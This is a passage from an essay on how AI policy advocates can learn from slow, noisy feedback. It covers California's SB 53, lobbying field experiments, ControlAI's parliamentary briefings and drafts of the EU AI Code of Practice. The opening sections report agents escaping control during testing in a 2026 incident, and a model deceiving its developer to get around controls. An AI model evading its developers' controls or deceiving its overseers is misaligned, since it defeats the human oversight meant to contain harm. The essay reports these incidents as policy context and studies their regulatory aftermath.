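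The reason is how the law defines a critical safety incident. As the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to Mission Local, the deception also has to happen outside an evaluation, and the agents were being evaluated. Incidents at Anthropic and Meta that were disclosed later also fell outside the law.

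The public learned about the hack in other ways. OpenAI announced it, then gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research limited access to investigate. They could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. California found out more through its ordinary legal powers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

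The California Attorney General sued OpenAI within four months of the hack, but not obviously under SB 53. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's much older unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. If the state wins, advocates of SB 53 may learn little about their own law.

Company behaviour has also changed. OpenAI reported that it was isolating its test environments better, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who dates the company's efforts from the hack. Embarrassment, fear of lawsuits and a wish not to lose control of its own systems could each explain these efforts, even if SB 53 had no effect.

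The clearest effect of SB 53 so far is that other states have copied it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits the law with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report also describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. It is too early to judge whether the law has done this, partly because outsiders can't see the evidence. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Fisher Phillips, another law firm, gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the state to begin publishing anonymised annual summaries. So far, outsiders know that other states copied the law and that it missed the year's best-known AI accident, but not how many companies comply or whether it has prevented any harm.

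### Opposite lessons from the same events

An advocate who worked on both bills has now been through nearly three years of eventful policy-making and will certainly have drawn lessons from it, but the events are consistent with several different lessons.

Wiener's lesson is that compromise gave up too much. He believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, thinks the first bill would have let California start setting up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Someone who accepts these claims will hold out for a stronger bill next time.

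Newsom's office draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that California got a law designed to be updated as threats change. This view has some merit. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to toughen the law it had opposed. An advocate could reasonably conclude that it is worth passing a weak law and strengthening it when an accident creates the opportunity.

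Two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, said after the hack that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level. If he is right, both bills were a distraction. An advocate who favors starting with ambitious bills could argue that SB 1047 was worth proposing even though it failed, because without the veto Newsom might never have convened the experts whose report shaped SB 53.

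Each lesson depends on something that nobody observed, so more facts about what did happen would help only a little. Wiener's lesson holds only if the state would have enforced SB 1047 well and an annual audit would have reached OpenAI's test environment before July 2026. The case for compromise holds only if a tougher bill could not have passed in 2025. The case for bold bids holds only if SB 53 would have failed, or been weaker, had Wiener started with it.

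The lesson that seems obvious also depends on when someone draws it. In June 2026, the advocate could point to a law in force, a similar one in New York and no publicly known disaster, and compromise looked wise. By August, an accident at one company had made it look naive to many of the same people, even though the decision and the information behind it were the same.

Some of what the advocate learned will also go out of date. After two rounds of negotiation, the advocate knows a good deal about what Gavin Newsom will sign, but Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

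### How many cases it takes

An advocate might hope that the ambiguities average out over a career. Even if we count only clear yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a committee will pass a bill, how many does it take to tell a skilled person from someone guessing?

A fair test should rarely pass a guesser and should usually pass a skilled person. Let a guesser, who is right half the time, have a 5 percent chance of passing, and let a skilled person have an 80 percent chance. If the skilled person is right a share *p* of the time, the number of independent cases needed is approximately

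*n* = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent.

| True hit rate | Cases needed | At four resolved cases a year | At five experiments a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37 | 9 years | 7 weeks |
| 60% | 153 | 38 years | 31 weeks |

This test needs 37 cases, not the earlier 25, because it must detect skill four times out of five. With 25 cases, someone who is right 70 percent of the time has only about an even chance of being told apart from someone who is guessing.

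The wait in policy work is even longer than these numbers, which assume that the cases are independent. Someone who predicted in 2025 that SB 53 would pass, that New York would pass something similar and that Illinois would follow made three predictions that all depended partly on the same public mood and industry lobbying. If the four cases in each year have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as two independent ones, and the wait grows from 9 years to nearly 18. A researcher's experiments also overlap, since they share code and data, but losing half the information means waiting 15 weeks instead of 7.

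Hit rates also mislead when one outcome is much more common. If 10 of 100 bills pass, a person who predicts failure every time is right 90 times without knowing anything about any particular bill. Suppose a well-informed staffer names 14 bills as likely to pass, and 6 of them do. With 8 false alarms and 4 misses, the staffer is right 88 times. But the bills the staffer named passed 43 percent of the time, more than four times the usual rate, which is useful to anyone deciding where to spend the next month. A track record therefore means little until someone compares it with what a simple rule, such as always predicting failure, would have scored on the same cases.

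Successes can also vary widely in value. In *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time*, technologists who advise policymakers write that most of their engagement has no discernible impact, but that when they do make a difference, it is much bigger than they could achieve through academic work. If most of a career's value comes from two or three successes, a low success rate doesn't show poor judgment, and a high one may only mean that someone chooses easy goals.

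### When nothing happens for four years

Asking people how often policy changes gives a biased answer, because they tend to remember the issues that ended in a law. To avoid this bias, the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues sampled registered lobbyists in Washington at random for *Lobbying and Policy Change*, published in 2009. They asked each one about their recent work, which brought in obscure issues as well as famous ones. They identified 98 issues, interviewed more than 300 people, and followed each issue for four years.

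Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy had not changed on about 60 percent of the issues by the end of their study. When policy did change, it tended to change substantially. They also found only a weak relationship between how much money advocates had and whether they got what they wanted.

So in that sample, a person who always predicted "no change" would have been right about 60 percent of the time. By the table above, it takes 153 cases to tell that hit rate from guessing, and even then the person's apparent skill might only be a habit of predicting no change. The base rate for AI policy today may well be different, because the study covered federal issues around the turn of the century, and California went from a veto to a signed law in a year.

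The result also means that people on different sides get different feedback when policy doesn't change. A lobbyist who defends the existing rules wins whenever they stay in place, and can build a strong record without having persuaded anyone. An advocate of new rules may work for four years, see no change, and still not know whether the effort was useless or would contribute to a success in year six.

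### What delay does to learning

Slow feedback delays learning, and laboratory experiments suggest that it also makes people learn worse, even in simple settings with fixed rules. Patience alone may therefore not be enough.

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer had people play a fire chief on a computer. They sent units to fight a spreading forest fire and received reports on what the units were doing. Players did considerably worse when the reports arrived late, even if the delay was short. They could have compensated by letting the units act more on their own initiative, but they kept giving orders based on outdated reports, and Brehmer found little sign that they delegated more.

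In a study published in 1995, Ernst Diehl and John Sterman had people play a business game in which they tried to keep a company's inventory at the right level while sales fluctuated. The researchers varied how long a change in production took to affect inventory and how strongly the players' decisions affected later sales. As these delays and side effects grew, the players fell further short of the best achievable results. They took too little account of the effects still to come from their earlier decisions.

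Practitioners have advantages that these players lacked, including colleagues, written records and months to think. But their feedback takes years rather than minutes, and the rules change while they wait. California may be an example of acting before feedback arrives. According to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, the attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI advances. They introduced it around the start of December 2026, weeks before the state's first summaries of SB 53 incident reports are due. The hack may be reason enough not to wait. But if companies become more careful in 2027, it will be hard to tell which law, if any, they were responding to.

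### Working out who caused what

Organisations that exist to influence policy have tried hard to measure whether they succeed, but most are dissatisfied with their measures. Bressan and Hoxtell (2023) interviewed people at think tanks around the world for *Whose Bright Idea Was That?* None claimed to have a measurement system they found useful in all respects, and most doubted at least some of the numbers they collected. Website visits and citations are easy to count, but they measure whether people noticed the work rather than whether it changed anything.

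A think tank in Washington went further and built a full system, with templates, workflows and training materials. According to On Think Tanks' *The drive to impact starts downstream* (2026), an account by the think tank's co-founder, nobody used it. The account also describes a scale that an older British think tank once adopted, which ranks impact in stages: outreach, engagement, action and, at the top, implementation, where the work leads directly to legislation or policy change. Even the top stage reaches only the third of the six links, so the scale doesn't measure whether the law or policy did any good.

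Evaluators who want to do more than count often use process tracing. They start with a specific claim, such as "the governor's expert group caused SB 53's disclosure rules", and list what they should find if it is true and what they should find if a rival explanation is. Some evidence is necessary for the claim to hold. If Wiener had written the rules before the group made its recommendations, the claim would be seriously weakened. Other evidence is hard to explain any other way, such as an email in which a drafter copies in a recommendation and gives the source. Matching the wording of a memo to that of a bill can help for the same reason.

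The claim about the expert group passes the first kind of test, since the disclosure rules came after its recommendations and Senator Scott Wiener credited them. But the evidence also fits a rival explanation, because in another press release Wiener presented SB 53 as putting into law the safety commitments that AI companies had already made voluntarily. Both explanations can be true, and if either influence would have been enough alone, removing the other would not have changed the outcome. Process tracing is good at ruling out false claims of credit, and it can establish that advice reached the right person before the decision, but it rarely shows how much the advice mattered.

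How much advocates can learn from a policy outcome depends on their access to the decisions behind it. The health advocacy group 1Day Sooner campaigned for the World Health Organization (WHO) to speed up its approval of a malaria vaccine. The group expected approval in January at the earliest, but the WHO announced it a few days before Christmas. The group's head does not know whether the campaign helped. The same person is fairly confident of having made the difference in an earlier campaign to reimburse kidney donors, because they had seen some of the government's text before its release and could follow the decisions from inside.

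Where documents run out, evaluators have to ask people. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, ranks informants by what they know and what they stand to gain:

1. Well-informed people with a reason to play down the organisation's role, such as a rival group.
2. Well-informed people with no reason to mislead, such as an official who worked on the decision.
3. Well-informed people with a reason to exaggerate, such as a campaign partner.
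4. People who know less about what happened.

This ranking is useful for SB 53 but takes some care to apply. Wiener knows more about both bills than almost anyone, but he was running for Congress on AI safety when he declared SB 1047 vindicated, which puts his testimony on the third rung. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Encode credited the governor's office with helping to shape the final amendments. As a co-sponsor, Encode would normally have a reason to claim credit for itself, so this looks like first-rung evidence. But Newsom had not yet signed the bill, and Encode may have wanted people to think he supported it.

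Some evaluators would put more trust in insiders. *Say it with confidence* (On Think Tanks, 2025), written by an evaluator who had long regarded attribution as "a mirage", argues that testimony from a varied and well-informed group is evidence of impact in its own right. The evaluator's view changed after interviews with dozens of ministers, senior researchers and civil society leaders about a WHO-hosted alliance that had supported health research for more than twenty years. Many said, with specific examples, that certain policies would not have happened without the alliance.

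This is better evidence than a download count. But some of the examples were careers that had flourished thanks to the alliance's grants and introductions, so at least some of the people with the most to tell also had reason to be grateful to it. Insiders also see only what happened. Even a sincere, well-informed minister who knows that the alliance supplied an idea may not know whether the same idea would have come from elsewhere a year later.

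### When people disagree about the direction

All of these methods estimate how much an advocate contributed to a result. In AI policy, a more basic problem is that well-informed people disagree about whether some results were good.

One long-time critic within the AI safety community suspects that the movement's behind-the-scenes policy work has, on balance, made things worse. In the critic's view, export controls on advanced chips, which many advocates count as a success, may be driving an arms race between the United States and China. Responsible scaling policies, in which companies set their own safety thresholds, may have achieved little and delayed regulation that doesn't depend on the companies' cooperation. President Biden's executive order on AI may have made extinction risk a partisan issue by bundling it with more familiar concerns. The critic's explanation is that people working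 behind the scenes often could not state their real motives in public, so they never built the support that strong measures need. The critic stresses that all this is a best guess, held with low confidence.

Defenders of policy work answer that AI would have become a political issue anyway. To them, the question is whether careful advocates make polarisation worse or milder than it would otherwise have been, and they argue that a group can reduce the danger by building relationships with offices in both parties. They add that someone has to turn broad concern into workable rules, and the critic agrees.

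Neither side can prove its case with the existing evidence. To know whether export controls fed an arms race, we would need to know how the two countries would have behaved without the controls, and the two countries had plenty of other reasons for rivalry. To test the defenders' claim about polarisation, we would need to know what would have happened without the advocacy. My own reading of the argument about company policies is also inconclusive.

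SB 53 is consistent with both views of the company policies. Wiener presented it as turning voluntary commitments into law, so the commitments may have helped make regulation possible. They may equally have limited how strict it became, leaving California with a law that mostly requires what the companies had already chosen to do.

This disagreement also makes it harder to count cases. A practitioner who helped with the executive order would record it as a success, while the critic would record a failure. Thirty-seven cases are enough to recognise a 70 percent hit rate only if people agree on which ones were hits.

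## Reading the reactions of staff and legislators

A practitioner may have to wait years for a policy outcome but still gets plenty of feedback from legislators and their staff. Within minutes of hearing an idea, a legislator or staffer may look lost or ask a good question. Within weeks, the office may request more material, introduce a colleague or publicly back the proposal. These reactions are early signals, meaning things a practitioner observes soon after a policy action and long before its effects. They provide evidence about the first steps between writing a memo and preventing a harm, and people who brief legislators every week base many of their hunches on them.

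### Understanding, liking and acting

After a meeting that felt good, a governance practitioner can easily confuse being liked with being understood, or take either as a sign that the office will act. Different reactions are evidence of each of these three things.

| Reaction | Usual wait | What it mainly tests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confused question | Minutes | Whether the explanation was clear | Tiredness or distraction |
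| Warmth and thanks | Minutes | Whether the listener likes the speaker | Good manners, which are part of the job |
| A request for a follow-up document | Minutes to days | Whether the subject is useful to the office | A polite way to end the meeting |
| An introduction to a colleague | Days to weeks | Whether the person will spend some of their own credit | A wish to pass the subject on |
| A public commitment | Minutes to months | Whether the office will take a political risk | Pressure from constituents or colleagues |

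Confusion is probably the most trustworthy reaction, because hardly anyone fakes it. Staff at the advocacy group ControlAI found that UK parliamentarians were often surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users, so the group's briefings explain that AI is "grown, not built". If the next listener asks a sharper question, the briefer knows within the hour that the explanation has improved. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what a single lawmaker could do, and the briefer has since brought up next steps earlier.

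That briefer, Leticia García Martínez, compares the work to tennis, which people learn by playing rather than reading about it. With practice, a briefer learns to sense when a listener's attention is slipping and which examples work. This seems right for attention and clarity, where the cues are good and the feedback is quick. But a tennis player also sees whether each serve lands in, while a briefer who judges from a listener's face whether an office will act can check that judgment only by finding out later what the office did.

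### ControlAI's briefings

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians on the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Eight further meetings were with staff only. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that at least 80 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. Many welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions".

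They were also polite, as parliamentarians and their staff nearly always are, and didn't tell visitors that a meeting had been a waste of time. ControlAI therefore relied on what García Martínez calls tangible signals, such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event in Parliament. The most important signal was support for the campaign's public statement, which cites warnings of extinction from AI scientists and company heads and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. One in three of the lawmakers agreed to support it. The other two-thirds had generally been just as courteous, so a briefer who took courtesy for support would have been wrong about most of them.

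Signing the statement took effort or political risk, so politeness alone would not have produced a signature. ControlAI got signatures by asking for them. MIT Communication Lab's *Congressional Hill Meeting*, a guide for scientists, advises visitors to make a clear and specific request for what the office should do right after the meeting. The advice is meant to help visitors persuade, but a request also helps them learn from the meeting, because the office has to agree, refuse or visibly avoid answering.

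By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a later assessment by lgonza and a co-author, counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. It estimates that about 48.5 percent of parliamentarians who had not signed before a meeting did so afterwards. Both assessors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they invited ControlAI to comment on their draft. That is a reason to discount their praise, though public signatures are harder to exaggerate than private enthusiasm.

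These figures imply a large improvement. If a third of the first 70 people signed, and 48.5 percent of the first 160, then about 60 percent of the next 90 must have signed. This estimate is rough because the counting rules may have changed a little between the two accounts. Still, a briefer whose success rate nearly doubles will naturally feel much better at briefing.

Some of that feeling is probably justified, but the audience had changed too. García Martínez reports that after the first 40 to 50 signatures, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to sign once people they trusted had done so. More constituents were also writing to their MPs, and deepfakes had become a political issue. Nobody can tell from the success rate alone how much of the rise came from a better pitch.

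Signing also became easier, because the first supporters backed an unfamiliar claim almost alone, while the hundredth joined a large cross-party group. To find out who will do more, ControlAI now has to ask for something harder. In March 2026, MPs tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. A ControlAI supporter drafted it with the organisation's input, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. About 46 MPs had signed the statement by May, so at most about a quarter of them had co-sponsored the amendment. ControlAI may not have asked them all, but the gap suggests that MPs who sign a statement won't necessarily work on a law.

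### How much an offer of help is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why signals that take effort deserve much more weight than polite interest. Suppose a practitioner meets 100 offices, of which 20 will eventually act on the proposal and 80 will not. Polite interest comes from 90 percent of the offices that will act and 80 percent of those that won't. An offer of help, such as an introduction or comments on a draft, comes from 50 percent of the offices that will act and 5 percent of those that won't.

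| What the practitioner sees | Offices that will act | Offices that will not | Chance that such an office will act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite interest | 18 | 64 | 22% |
| No polite interest | 2 | 16 | 11% |
| An offer of help | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| No offer of help | 10 | 76 | 12% |

Before the meeting, each office has a 20 percent chance of acting. Polite interest raises this to only 22 percent, because the offices that won't act are nearly as polite as those that will. An offer of help raises it to 71 percent, because the offices that will act are ten times as likely to make one as those that won't. How much a reaction changes the estimate depends on this ratio, not on how pleasant or impressive the reaction was.

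Polite interest multiplies the odds that an office will act by only 1.125 (90/80). About 20 polite meetings would shift the odds as far as one offer of help, but only if each meeting were independent evidence. Meetings with the same staffer are not independent, because they mostly show that the staffer is polite.

The starting chance also matters. If only 5 offices in 100 will act, the same offer of help raises an office's chance of acting to just 34 percent. A practitioner who works on a subject that few offices care about should therefore expect most people who offer help not to follow through, even when their offers are sincere.

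Real practitioners don't know these percentages. They can estimate them by noting each office's reaction at the time and checking later what the office did. Without such notes, they may remember the warm meetings that led to action and forget the equally warm ones that didn't.

### Who agrees to a meeting

In May and June 2023, Akash, who then worked on governance projects at the Center for AI Safety, held about 50 to 70 meetings with US congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, reports that staff were grateful to meet someone who would answer basic questions, and were more open to talk of extinction than Akash had expected. But Akash warns that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and won't call anyone an idiot.

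More tangible signals were much rarer. Some staffers introduced Akash to colleagues or shared work their offices were drafting, and two of the introductions were to members of Congress. About 10 percent of offices said they were considering legislation of their own or a central role in another office's bill. Akash counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move a bill. Akash thinks most of the trip's value probably came from finding such allies. If so, most of the meetings, however friendly, contributed little directly.

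Many staffers asked Akash for draft legislation, which he didn't have. In hindsight, he would have brought some, because staff seem to take a visitor with a draft more seriously. A draft would also have made the meetings more informative, since staff have to respond to its specific wording, whereas they can praise a general idea without deciding anything.

A commenter on the dialogue, who had tried policy work in Washington starting in 2018, was less impressed by the reception. The commenter thinks that a small share of members of Congress hold most of the power and that the less powerful half are the easiest to meet. In this account, their staff meet as many people as possible and make them feel heard, partly to hide how little influence the office has, and many staffers are hired because they are good at pretending to listen.

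This is one person's account, and it may be too cynical, but Akash agreed that committees and their chairs matter a lot. If the commenter is even partly right, an easy meeting is weak evidence of progress, and a practitioner who has had sixty such meetings may have learned mainly how less powerful offices behave. Three years later, volunteers who lobbied Congress about AI faced the same uncertainty. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes their meetings with staff as hard to evaluate, despite useful questions and some signs of engagement.

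ControlAI's figures have a similar limit, because they cover only people who accepted a briefing. Many of them had no known interest in AI and accepted after a cold email and several reminders, so the sample is broader than a list of sympathisers. But the roughly 46 MPs who had signed by May 2026 were only 7 percent of the 650 in the House of Commons, and the 48.5 percent rate doesn't imply that half of the remaining 600 would sign if they were briefed.

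### What lobbying experiments have found

An advocate can't know what a meeting achieved unless they know what the office would have done without it. Researchers estimate this in field experiments by randomly choosing which offices a lobbyist approaches, or how the lobbyist approaches them.

For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with a liberal advocacy group that wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 offices in the House of Representatives to meet with about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices described these members as "local campaign donors", while the emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents" and differed in little else.

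A member of Congress or a chief of staff met 12.5 percent of the groups described as donors and 2.4 percent of those described as constituents. These percentages represent only 8 and 3 meetings, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The label made little difference to whether a group got a meeting at all, since 52 percent of the donor groups and 57 percent of the constituent groups did. An advocate who gets an hour with a chief of staff may think the argument is persuasive, when the office may be responding to who is asking. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a digest of research for campaigners, likewise reports that constituents and donors get meetings with elected officials more easily.

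Better access did not visibly lead to action. Nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, an equal share of each group, and several were from offices that had never answered the request. Kalla and Broockman rightly warn that nine cases are too few to show much about whether access changes what legislators do. But an advocate who had met one of the nine would have been tempted to claim credit for the cosponsorship.

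*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) measured whether legislators publicly supported particular proposals. The first of its four experiments took place in 2016 in a southern state legislature, with 81 legislators and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. A disabled veteran who had interned there and knew many of the members briefed randomly chosen legislators in their offices on four of the bills each. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, so the result depends little on who was willing to see him.

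That month had no detectable effect on cosponsorship, though most advocates would consider it excellent. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills he was assigned to brief them on, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between the bills, the estimated effect was −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. A gain of two or three points is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

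A staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to other legislators, who cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an advocate. But by chance the staffer had been given some unusually popular bills. After they adjusted for this, the effect was 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. An experiment with the same staffer a year earlier found a gain of about 5 points, so the conclusion may well be right, but the 2016 data alone don't establish it.

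The other three experiments, in a northern state, each covered about 200 legislators. A college's lobbyist or the president of a trade association emailed them research on education funding and asked them to tweet their support. Very few did, and those who received the research were no more likely to tweet than the others. Some offices replied with form letters that thanked the lobbyist for "sharing your views" and praised education without taking a position. One legislator replied personally, "I am on board", and was already talking to the chair of the higher education committee. A practitioner who read only these replies could reasonably have thought the campaign was doing well.

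Other experiments have found effects, which seem to depend on who does the lobbying and where. Camp and colleagues cite a study by Yan (2020), in which a call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) cites, as evidence that lobbying influences behaviour, a 2009 experiment by Daniel Bergan in which supporters of a bill emailed randomly chosen state legislators, who became more likely to vote for it. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbyists could win a legislator's public support by taking one of the legislator's staff to dinner, but not by meeting the staffer in the capitol.

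The dinner result makes it harder to separate liking a speaker from acting on the argument. A colleague of García Martínez once let an MP queue for coffee before a short meeting, reasoning that people who rush through their talking points don't build relationships. If personal warmth helps produce support, it is worth cultivating. But support won that way is weaker evidence that the argument was good, and an advocate who can't tell whether warmth or the argument won the support may credit the wrong one.

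None of these experiments tested a campaign quite like ControlAI's. Camp and colleagues studied bills that had already been drafted, when lobbyists may have little left to influence. Many of those bills had support without any lobbying, whereas ControlAI was asking parliamentarians to sign a new statement on a subject most had barely considered, and hardly any would have endorsed it unprompted. It is unclear how much the briefing added to the request. If all 160 or so meetings had been with people who had not yet signed, a rate of 48.5 percent would account for about 78 signatures. The other 45 or so supporters must have signed by email or before their meeting began, so a request was apparently enough for some people.

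### When staff predict what others will do

Staff and legislators also give advice, which is different from a reaction but easy to confuse with one. When ControlAI first showed its statement to several staffers and MPs, they all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". At times García Martínez believed them, but more than 100 parliamentarians later signed the statement.

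García Martínez concludes that people overreact to early feedback and should ask how many people it came from. García Martínez would want far more evidence before changing course on ideas at the core of a campaign. Sample size matters, but it was probably not the main problem here. The advisers all agreed, and ten more who shared their assumption would have agreed too. They had little experience to go on, because they were predicting how other people would respond to a request that hardly anyone had yet made. Asking a few dozen legislators to sign was a better test than polling more advisers.

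Setting a higher bar for ideas one cares about is also risky, because it protects a bad message as much as it protects a good one from premature dilution. Campaigners who ignored the same advice and failed are less likely to publish what they learned than those who succeeded.

Staff can be badly wrong about what other people think, even on subjects close to their daily work. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) and found that the staff systematically misjudged what their constituents wanted. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed views of their constituents' opinions. Staff hear from the people who write and visit, who may differ a lot from the people who don't.

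A staffer who says "my boss won't sign this" is probably worth believing, since staffers see their boss make decisions every week. The same staffer's claim that "nobody in Parliament will sign this" deserves far less weight.

### Hundreds of legislators or a handful of officials

Practitioners who brief legislators get an unusual number of chances to learn. García Martínez's 140 briefings took about 17 months, or roughly eight a month. Suppose that before each request, a briefer writes down a prediction of whether the person will sign. At that pace, the 37 cases needed to recognise a 70 percent hit rate would take less than five months, and the 153 needed for a 60 percent rate would take about a year and a half. When only a third of people sign, though, the briefer has to do better than always predicting "no", which is right two times in three.

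Experimenting is also low-risk because if a new example doesn't persuade one MP, there are hundreds of others. García Martínez suggests keeping about 80 percent of a pitch fixed and using the rest to try new arguments. Choosing at random who hears which version would make the comparison fairer.

One adviser whose work includes briefing ministerial offices in Paris thinks that only three or four people in an executive office may matter. They are all connected, so their reactions are not independent, and a clumsy meeting with one can damage relations with the rest. The adviser therefore prefers to start by helping officials with whatever they are working on that month, and to raise larger concerns after earning their trust. This is a sensible way to protect the relationship, but it gives the adviser fewer chances to test the argument they most want to make.

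Executive officials also rarely give the clearest signals, because they generally can't sign a campaign's statement. An adviser has to rely on less public signs, such as an official calling weeks later with a question or the adviser's wording turning up in a document. Such a call is better evidence than thanks at the end of a meeting because it takes some trust, but it may show only that the official finds the adviser helpful. An adviser who stays helpful by avoiding unwelcome subjects will keep getting calls, and because the work is private, few outsiders can point out the mistake.

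An adviser may learn over the years to read one official very well, but much of that skill loses its value when the official changes jobs or the government falls. By contrast, someone who has briefed 140 legislators has learned something about legislators in general.

That knowledge may not extend to ministers. In the UK, lgonza counts at least 530 documented ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. If a minister's office hired one of ControlAI's briefers, their skill at explaining AI would probably carry over. But their sense of who will act comes from dealing with backbench MPs and peers, who take different risks from ministers when they say yes.

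## Reading changes in drafts and replies from agencies

Someone who comments in writing on a draft rule can compare the comment with the next version, whereas a briefer usually has to guess what an MP made of an argument. Many agencies and drafting committees also explain their changes. The new drafts and explanations are more exact feedback than a listener's expression, and they arrive long before anyone knows whether the rule works. But people easily read too much into them, because a change that matches a request looks like a result of the request.

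### Three drafts and a final text

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is useful for learning to read drafts because its drafters published three within four months and explained many of their changes. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the voluntary Code as a way to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act while other bodies write technical standards. The Code's strictest chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk".

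The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting. They had 427 submissions from a general consultation and received 354 more responses after the first draft. They published a second draft three weeks after that comment period closed. The dates below come mostly from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

| Text | Published | Comments due | Outside assessment of a model before release |
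|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | Required, with the details open |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | Required only for some risks |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Still required, to the annoyance of industry |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | Required, with two exceptions |

The last column follows one provision, on whether people outside a company must test its model before release. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs wanted companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". They also listed open questions, including when such testing would be unnecessary and how to allow for a shortage of qualified testers. A commenter could see from these questions where the text might still change.

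Five weeks later, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs narrowed the duty to use outside assessors. A company now needed them for a given risk only if it could not show that its model added nothing to the danger from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could assess the risk internally and explain why.

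The final version, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires independent evaluators to test the model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, or unless the company has searched early and failed to find anyone qualified. A public call that stays open for 20 business days would count as such a search. A company that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

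Whether the provision became weaker depends on which two texts one compares. The final text gives companies two exceptions that the first draft did not. Compared with the second draft, it is stricter in one way and looser in another. A company that finds no evaluator now has to do more than explain itself, but a company that lacks expertise no longer needs outside evaluators if its model closely resembles an older one. An advocate of outside testing who read only the second draft would have learned a different lesson from one who read only the final text.

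A later draft can also reverse a change. The first draft required companies to report near-misses as well as serious incidents, but the second, in December, only encouraged them to report near-misses. By March 2025, an industry-friendly submission on the third draft included a request to remove an obligation to report near-misses, so the December change had not lasted. The chairs had warned in their opening statement to the second draft that a suggestion they adopted might not stay in the final Code, and that they might not yet have got to a passage they left unchanged.

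### Comparing a submission with the next text

That submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, is in the German parliament's lobby register. It suggests about fifteen amendments, most of them specific enough to check against the final text. One would have made outside assessment optional, but the chairs did not adopt it. Another would have removed "harmful manipulation" from the main list of systemic risks, where it remains. A third would have dropped detailed credentials, such as a PhD, for the teams that evaluate models. In the final text, a PhD is one of several "indicative" qualifications, and three years of relevant work is also enough.

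The third request looks like at least a partial success. Judging how much changed requires comparing the final sentence with the matching sentence in the third draft, not with how the submission described that sentence. People who want a rule changed tend to describe it at its most rigid, so if they compare the final text with their own description, they will see a bigger concession than the drafters made.

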